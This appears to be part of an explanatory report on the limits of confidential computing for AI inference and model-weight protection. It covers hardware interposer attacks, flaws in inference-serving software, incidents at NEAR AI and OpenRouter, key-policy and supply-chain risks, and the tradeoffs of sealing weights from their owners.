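The stricter mode, cryptographic integrity, stops one guest from tampering with another's memory, but attackers can still tamper with their own guest's memory. De Meulemeester and colleagues started a guest with a program of their choice and replaced its launch measurement with that of a legitimate workload. In both modes, the TDX module then issued a valid report with the false measurement. A model owner who requires cryptographic integrity would protect prompts and weights in guests that are already running, but could still send the key for the weights to an attacker's guest.

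SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that the attack had a more limited effect on AMD's SEV-SNP and that no simple software patch can fix the flaw. Intel had earlier told the TEE.fail team that it could not change the memory encryption of existing processors with a microcode update.

### Which insiders could do it

De Meulemeester and colleagues list technicians, system administrators and contractors who can reach the server racks. They also consider people who tamper with a machine during delivery, and governments that compel a company to give them access. Two-person approval would offer little protection in the last case, because the company is cooperating.

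Inside a large cloud company, the two requirements usually belong to different jobs. An engineer who can replace the hypervisor may work hundreds of kilometres from the building, and the technician who replaces memory modules does not need to log in to the hypervisor. DDRop therefore requires one person with both roles or two people who conspire. An outsider with a hypervisor zero-day could also bribe a technician to do a few minutes' work. All of these are harder than having an administrator copy memory with a normal command. There seems to be no public case of an interposer in a working data centre, though somebody did hide a recording device at OpenAI.

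This separation disappears when a developer installs its model on a customer's premises, as Google does with Gemini. The customer's staff both run the host's software and have the keys to the room. They can take as long as they like, and their employer owns any cameras that might record them. The chip makers' exclusion of physical attacks matters most at such sites. But the Ars Technica reporter found that all three chip makers promote enclaves for servers in remote locations, where physical access is a leading threat.

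### Locks, location checks and start-up tests

Guards, cameras, locked racks and records of who opened which machine are the oldest defenses against physical access, and Intel advises customers to find out how well a platform is physically protected before they trust it. These safeguards plausibly stop most opportunists. How well they stop a technician with a legitimate reason to open the server is unknown, because no cloud company appears to have published a test. The operator also controls these safeguards, so a customer who relies on them is trusting the operator again, which ANSSI recommends doing openly. Apple reduces that dependence by keeping its own record of the Google hardware it uses.

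Location checks can help stop an attacker who runs a server at home. Intel notes that platform owners can show which machines they control by identifying the certificates they hold. A key service could then refuse any chip that is not on a list of those machines. According to Chuang and colleagues, several blockchain services are introducing such checks, either on the data centre or on individual processors. This should make most stolen keys useless, since few thieves could take one from a listed machine. An insider at a listed site could still steal a key and might then forge that machine's reports from anywhere. The cloud company also usually has to vouch for the list.

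Start-up checks have the weakest record. Intel and AMD added software fixes after BadRAM, a 2024 attack by some of the same researchers. KU Leuven, where several of them work, presented Battering RAM as evidence that the hardware remained exposed despite those fixes. A start-up test can catch only a board that interferes during start-up, and DDRop's board uses switches that the attacker can operate afterward. The board also runs at normal speed, so checking for a slow memory bus no longer reveals an interposer.

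Cryptographic integrity is the defense with the best evidence. Intel recommends it against attacks like Battering RAM, and it is available on fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6 models with performance cores. DDRop's results support the recommendation for guests that are already running. Cryptographic integrity probably would not stop TEE.fail, because a board that only reads memory traffic changes nothing for the authentication code to detect, and the ciphertext still repeats.

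Programs can also hide repetition themselves. According to Ars Technica's coverage of TEE.fail, which another reader quoted beneath Schneier's post, the researchers suggested storing a changing 64-bit counter next to every 64 bits of data. This doubles the memory the data needs, which may be worthwhile for a few kilobytes of keys but hardly for a model's weights. It also doesn't protect against stale data.

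TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* describes physical protection for other AMD chips, adaptive processors for uses such as defence and finance. They have a layer of sensors and won't start if somebody removes it. Samples are due in the second half of 2027. The sensors protect only the chip, so the same approach on a server processor would still leave the wires to its memory modules exposed.

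### Tests that would settle it

Part of the dispute is about what "insider" means, which no experiment can resolve, but the factual part can be tested. A cloud company could let an independent team with an ordinary technician's badge fit harmless dummy boards to production servers, then record how many the company's staff found and how soon. If staff found nearly all of them before anyone could have used them, the makers' reliance on locked buildings would look reasonable. If most stayed in place for weeks, customers should treat every technician as someone who can help read their data.

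Researchers could also repeat TEE.fail and DDRop against a key service that accepts only listed machines with cryptographic integrity switched on. That combination is the strongest a customer can ask for on current hardware, and apparently no one has published an attempt to break it from inside a listed site. A lasting repair needs counters that scale to a terabyte of memory without the overhead of earlier designs. Chuang and colleagues call for research on such counters and expect interposers to keep working until a processor has them.

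## Which flaws and which people remain inside the protected boundary?

Interposers and malicious hypervisors attack a protected guest from outside, but the guest's own code can also have flaws, and a TEE does not protect against those. If an attacker gets a program running inside the guest, the processor decrypts memory for that program just as it does for the inference server. The hardware also doesn't protect against the people who decide which code to approve and who can have the keys.

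Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish risks a company inherits from risks it introduces. Inherited risks, which they call "systemic", come with the parts the company relies on, such as the processor, the GPU and the encryption algorithms. The company usually has to wait for the maker to fix these flaws, though it can install the fixes promptly. Introduced risks come from how the company builds and configures its own service. They include flaws in third-party software that the company put inside the guest, because it could have left that software out or isolated it.

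### An intruder on a confidential server

Between 6 and 8 November 2026, an attacker ran code on an inference server at NEAR AI, a company that sells confidential inference. The server used SGLang, an open-source program for serving models. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026), a volunteer auditor's account of such services, traces the attack to an SGLang control route that replaces a model's weights and runs the data it receives as code. An administrator password should protect this route, but NEAR had never set one. Only NEAR's proxy, which passes outside requests to the model, could have blocked the attacker's request, and a bug in the proxy let it through.

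NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) states that on 8 November the intruder could have observed requests on that server, including those in confidential mode, but does not say whether they did. From the server, the intruder reached an internal system and downloaded the account details of about 100 users. They also got into 18 AI agents on an older deployment that ran outside any TEE, and retrieved chat histories and logs.

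Neither account describes a hardware failure. The guest had started with the approved code, and the attacker's code arrived afterwards, so the launch digest would still have matched. A doctor's device that checked the attestation report that day would have accepted the server and sent the question.

In its report, NEAR blames the SGLang flaw and does not mention the missing password or the proxy bug. NEAR controlled both, and handling either one properly would have stopped this attack.

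### Flaws in the software that serves models

vLLM, another widely used serving program, had a flaw that an ordinary user could exploit by sending a picture. NVD's *CVE-2026-22778*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, explains that an invalid image caused an error and that vLLM sent the error message back to the user. The message contained a memory address. Operating systems place programs at random addresses so that attackers cannot aim at them, and this one leak cut the attacker's search from four billion guesses to about eight. The attacker could then send a second file that overflowed a buffer in a video and image decoder, and use the address to run code. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* traces the overflow to a separate bug in the decoder, which vLLM's developers had not written.

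A TEE would not have helped. The attacker needs no control over the host, and the guest that decodes the harmful file also holds the weights and other users' prompts.

Other flaws allow an attack before the server receives its first request. Versions of vLLM from 0.10.1 until the fix in 0.14.0 could run Python code from a model's files during startup, according to *CVE-2026-22807* from CERT.hr, Croatia's computer emergency team. vLLM has a setting that forbids this, but Red Hat's *CVE-2026-4944* describes a later flaw that overrode the user's explicit refusal for two families of models.

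Memory encryption alone does not stop a malicious host from tampering with a model's files, but attestation can help. If the guest loads the files from the host's disks, the host could add a program to them, and the guest would run it. A guest that accepts only files matching a fingerprint in its measured image would reject the addition. But if the company downloads a poisoned model from a public website and approves it, the guest will accept the model because its files match the fingerprint.

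The same flaw can appear in several products when developers copy code between them. The Hacker News (2025) reported in November that Oligo Security had found one such flaw, an unsafe way of unpacking incoming data, in serving software from Meta, NVIDIA and Microsoft, and in vLLM and SGLang. A TEE would not prevent attacks that exploit this flaw either. A malicious host controls the guest's network, so it could send the harmful data itself if the guest left the channel open.

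A confidential virtual machine also contains an operating system, usually Linux, so long-hidden kernel bugs of the kind Pebblebed counted exist inside the boundary as well as outside it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a less obvious attack on the small client programs that the guest runs to contact the key service or look up network addresses. An attacker on the host can pose as the server and send a reply that exploits a bug in the client.

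### Attacks on AI gateways

Many companies put a gateway between their applications and the models they use. The gateway forwards requests and stores the keys for paid access to each model. Microsoft security researchers Gund and Maniath (2026) described intrusions into a gateway and two related systems in *When AI infrastructure becomes the target*. They do not discuss TEEs, so the last column below is inferred from how each attack worked.

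| System | What the intruders did | Would a TEE have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, a gateway | Ran commands inside the gateway, probably through flaws in its exposed interface. Read model providers' keys and the database password from its memory, copied more keys from the database and mined cryptocurrency | No. The commands ran inside the gateway, where the processor would have decrypted the keys for them |
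| RAGFlow, which finds documents for a model to use | Changed the program's start-up files so that it sent out every new key an administrator entered | Partly. Measuring those files at each start could have exposed the change at the next restart, but not before |
| Kestra, which runs automated workflows | Probably bypassed the login, then read secrets belonging to neighbouring programs and mined cryptocurrency | Hardly. A separate virtual machine for each program could have protected the neighbours, with or without memory encryption |

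In October, the security company Check Point published two more LiteLLM flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Warning Over High-Risk Security Vulnerabilities* reports that anyone with an account on a vulnerable gateway could have taken it over. A TEE would not have helped because the fault was a missing permission check.

Users can keep their prompts from a gateway by encrypting them for the model's guest, so that the gateway forwards only ciphertext, but this encryption is easy to implement incorrectly. Venice, a reseller of AI services, offered it, but the key for encrypting the answers was outside the encrypted part of the message, and Venice's server rewrote that key on every request. Miller reports that an insider at Venice, or somebody who had broken into its servers, could have substituted their own key and read the answers.

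### Protection that the operator switched off

In November 2026, OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many AI providers, dropped three of them after researchers caught months of prompt theft. It also removed 125 endpoints from its list of services that promise not to keep users' data, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026). Miller explains that security researcher HD Moore had planted fake secrets in prompts and watched for anyone trying to use them.

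One of the three was apparently Phala, which sells only TEE-based inference. The intruders got in through its monitoring dashboard and breached a server running in a bypass mode meant for developers. Miller argues that a properly used TEE should have stopped the theft. A user whose software checks attestation before each prompt should be able to refuse a server in bypass mode. Users who choose a provider because its listing mentions a TEE may never make that check.

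### One edit to a key policy

A model owner that keeps its key in a cloud provider's key service might have a rule like this:

```
Release the weights' key if:
  the attested digest is 7c41...e9
```

An attacker who takes over the owner's administrator account adds a line:

```
Release the weights' key if:
  the attested digest is 7c41...e9
  or the request comes from user "backup-job"
```

The attacker logs in as "backup-job", asks for the key, copies the encrypted weights from the owner's cloud storage and deletes the extra line. The attacker now has the whole model without having accessed a protected machine, while the real inference servers keep running and pass every attestation check.

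Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a similar attack on an AWS customer and warn that anyone who can edit the policy can in effect decrypt the model. That includes an employee recruited or tricked by an outsider, and anyone who finds a login token on an infected laptop.

RAND recommends limits on outgoing data, but these would not catch the key, because an AES-256 key is only 32 bytes long. They could catch the encrypted weights file, but a company may guard that file less strictly because it is encrypted.

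The key service can record each request, which helps investigators but may not stop a theft that takes minutes. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline and connecting it only when a server needs to load the weights. This suits a deployment that starts a few servers a week better than one that adds and removes them all day.

### Why the cloud provider's key service brings the provider back

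If the cloud provider runs the key service, it controls both the program that checks attestation reports and the machines that program runs on. Its administrators could change the program to release the key to an ordinary server, and the owner's policy would look unchanged. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that the guarantee fails whenever anyone but the model owner controls a key service protected only by software rules.

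Many providers let customers create a key themselves, upload it, and delete it later. The provider's service has to hold the key to use it, so the provider can still decrypt with it until the customer deletes it.

A customer can keep the key on its own machines. This keeps the key from the provider only if those machines check the guest's attestation report themselves and encrypt the key so that only that guest can decrypt it. If the provider's service instead fetches the unwrapped key and passes it on, the provider can keep a copy.

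### Whoever builds the image or writes its code

Someone who builds the image can hide a program in it that copies out the weights. If the owner gets the expected digest from that builder, the owner will add the malicious image's digest to the approved list, and every later check will pass.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider the build environment an attractive target. At a 2016 security conference, researchers showed that tools for building Intel SGX enclaves were downloaded from the vendor's website over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker on the network could have replaced them. Academic designs often leave this problem out. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (Huang, Zhao et al., 2026), for example, relies on a small pre-approved guest image and excludes supply-chain attacks from its threat model.

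Application developers can expose prompts unintentionally. An engineer fixing a bug may add code that logs each request, and if the log is outside the guest, whoever runs the log server can read it. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists this among the things confidential computing does not prevent, along with malicious images, vulnerable inference code and dishonest key administrators. NEAR found that its own logs had exposed two customers' access keys. Measurement helps only if someone finds the logging in the source code behind the digest.

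### Retired images

An attacker can also exploit a retired image whose digest is still on an approved list. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this attack "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave".

In NEAR's case, the old digest may need to be removed in many places. NEAR installed the SGLang fix on all its servers, which protects prompts sent to those servers. But an attacker who can intercept a user's traffic could run the old image elsewhere, and any client that still accepts its digest would send prompts there. A model owner can remove the digest from its own key service's list but may have no way to update software on users' devices.

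### Stolen ciphertext and later decryption

A thief who copies encrypted weights can keep them until somebody steals the key or breaks the encryption. Re-encrypting the file does not help, since the thief still has the old version. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise against using one key for too many copies of a model, so that losing a key exposes less. They also warn that, because weights are so large, encrypting many models with the same key could exceed the amount of data a cipher can safely encrypt with one key.

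Broken encryption became a less remote worry in December 2026, when US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems now in use. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but that the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of classified and military networks to move faster to quantum-resistant encryption. OpenAI and Anthropic then confirmed that their unreleased models had found the weaknesses. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, adds that neither company will publish its methods and that both will switch their own systems by mid-2027.

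The public does not know which systems are affected, so outsiders cannot tell whether stolen weights are at risk. The delivery of the decryption key is probably the more likely weak point. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* reports experts' concern that quantum computers could break 256-bit elliptic-curve cryptography within a few years. Public-key methods like this commonly protect the key on its way to the guest. A thief who copied the encrypted weights and recorded that delivery could later recover the key and decrypt the weights. Owners can protect future deliveries by adopting quantum-resistant methods, but not deliveries that somebody has already recorded.

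Delay reduces the damage to a model owner because a three-year-old model is usually worth much less than a new one. Recorded prompts are the greater long-term concern because they can contain information that stays sensitive for longer, such as a patient's medical history.

### The model owner's own staff

Most of the known insiders at AI companies, including Linwei Ding and the OpenAI engineer, worked for the company whose secrets were at stake. Confidential computing was designed mainly to keep out people who work for other companies. The owner's own engineers write the code in the guest, approve its digest and control the key.

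A dishonest researcher can often steal the weights without going near the locked-down inference servers, because an easier copy exists elsewhere. A model usually finishes training on ordinary servers, so the owner's storage holds unencrypted copies before anyone prepares a protected version. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that an insecure backup could defeat the protection.

Confidential computing can still reduce the number of people an owner has to trust. If the guest has no remote login and the key service releases keys only to a guest with the approved digest, the engineers who run the inference service day to day cannot read the weights or the prompts. The much smaller group of people who approve images and edit the policy still can. To get this protection, the company must treat its own operations staff as it would treat a cloud provider's, and delete any other copies of the weights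 and prompts.

### Sealing the weights from their owner

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a modest and a strict version of their proposal to seal a dangerous model's weights from its owner. In the modest version, the company hardens the training servers, encrypts the finished weights and immediately destroys the unencrypted copy. Anyone with access during training could still have taken a copy, and it is hard to prove that no other copy survives. In the strict version, the company trains the model inside a TEE, so no unencrypted copy ever exists outside one.

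Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how much strict sealing would hinder a research team. The added computing time may be the smaller part of the burden, although a training run on thousands of GPUs might slow down more than Asad and Grunseid's eight-GPU test did.

The greater burden is likely to be on people's time. Engineers would lose the GPU tools that confidential mode removes, as well as the breakpoints and execution traces they use to find out why a run failed. Interpretability researchers, who study how a model works internally, need to examine its weights and intermediate results directly. With sealed weights, they would have to send an approved program into the TEE and receive only the outputs that its rules allow. If a laboratory's researchers tried 300 new programs a day and each took an hour to review, the laboratory would need about 40 full-time reviewers. Faster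 reviews would make it easier for a dishonest researcher to hide a function that leaks weights a little at a time.

A sealed key can also be lost. Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain that some current TEEs have no permanent protected storage, so engineers may have to keep the key in the memory of a guest that never shuts down. If that guest crashed and no other guest had the key, the company would lose the model. Keeping the key in several guests prevents this but gives attackers more targets.

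Companies could seal only their most dangerous models and let researchers experiment on smaller ones. But some faults appear only in full-size models, and safety researchers most need to study the most capable models.

### Remedies and their limits

Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise starting from an empty image and adding only what the program needs. The intruders at LiteLLM used Python and common download tools that were already installed, and a smaller image would have given them fewer tools. But an inference server needs a GPU driver and large numerical libraries, and many servers are Python programs. A server that accepts pictures also needs an image decoder, although a company could run the decoder in a separate guest that has neither the weights nor the key.

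Reproducible builds expose code that one builder has slipped in, but only if they cover every stage, from compiling the program to packaging the final image. Where that is impractical, specialists can use analysis tools to compare the finished program with its source code, which takes more effort and gives less certainty. Neither method finds an honest mistake in the source. NEAR publishes the code and configuration of its confidential service, and the lack of a password was visible in them.

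Miller describes how an outside reviewer, teemoon, which makes an Android app for NEAR's service, noted in August that SGLang's control routes required no password, and in September that only the proxy protected them. Its reviewers missed both the route that could run code and the bug in the proxy. Four volunteer reviews, one of them Miller's own, had missed Venice's key-swapping weakness before another researcher reported it. Miller knows of no professional audit of the software apart from a 2025 audit of dstack, a component several of these services share. None of the providers Miller looked at had a bug-reward programme that covered the software. These services are small and young, so paid audits might do considerably better, but the volunteers' record is a reason not to assume that software has been properly inspected just because it is open to inspection.

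Requiring several people to approve a policy change would have blocked the edit in the "backup-job" example, provided the stolen account could not also approve it for the others. A digest is just a string of characters, so approvers need a way to check what it represents. If the build is reproducible, each approver can rebuild the image from reviewed code and confirm that the digest matches. Adding a digest could require three people and a day's wait, while any one of them could remove a digest at once, so that a flawed image loses access quickly. A dishonest approver could then interrupt the service, but whoever runs the servers can already do that.

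If such a rule is a setting in an ordinary key service, an administrator with enough rights can switch it off. NVIDIA's model separates the people who control key release from those who administer the hosts, so one compromised account is not enough. A company can also run the approval program in its own attested guest, but new versions of that program must then be approved under the same rule.
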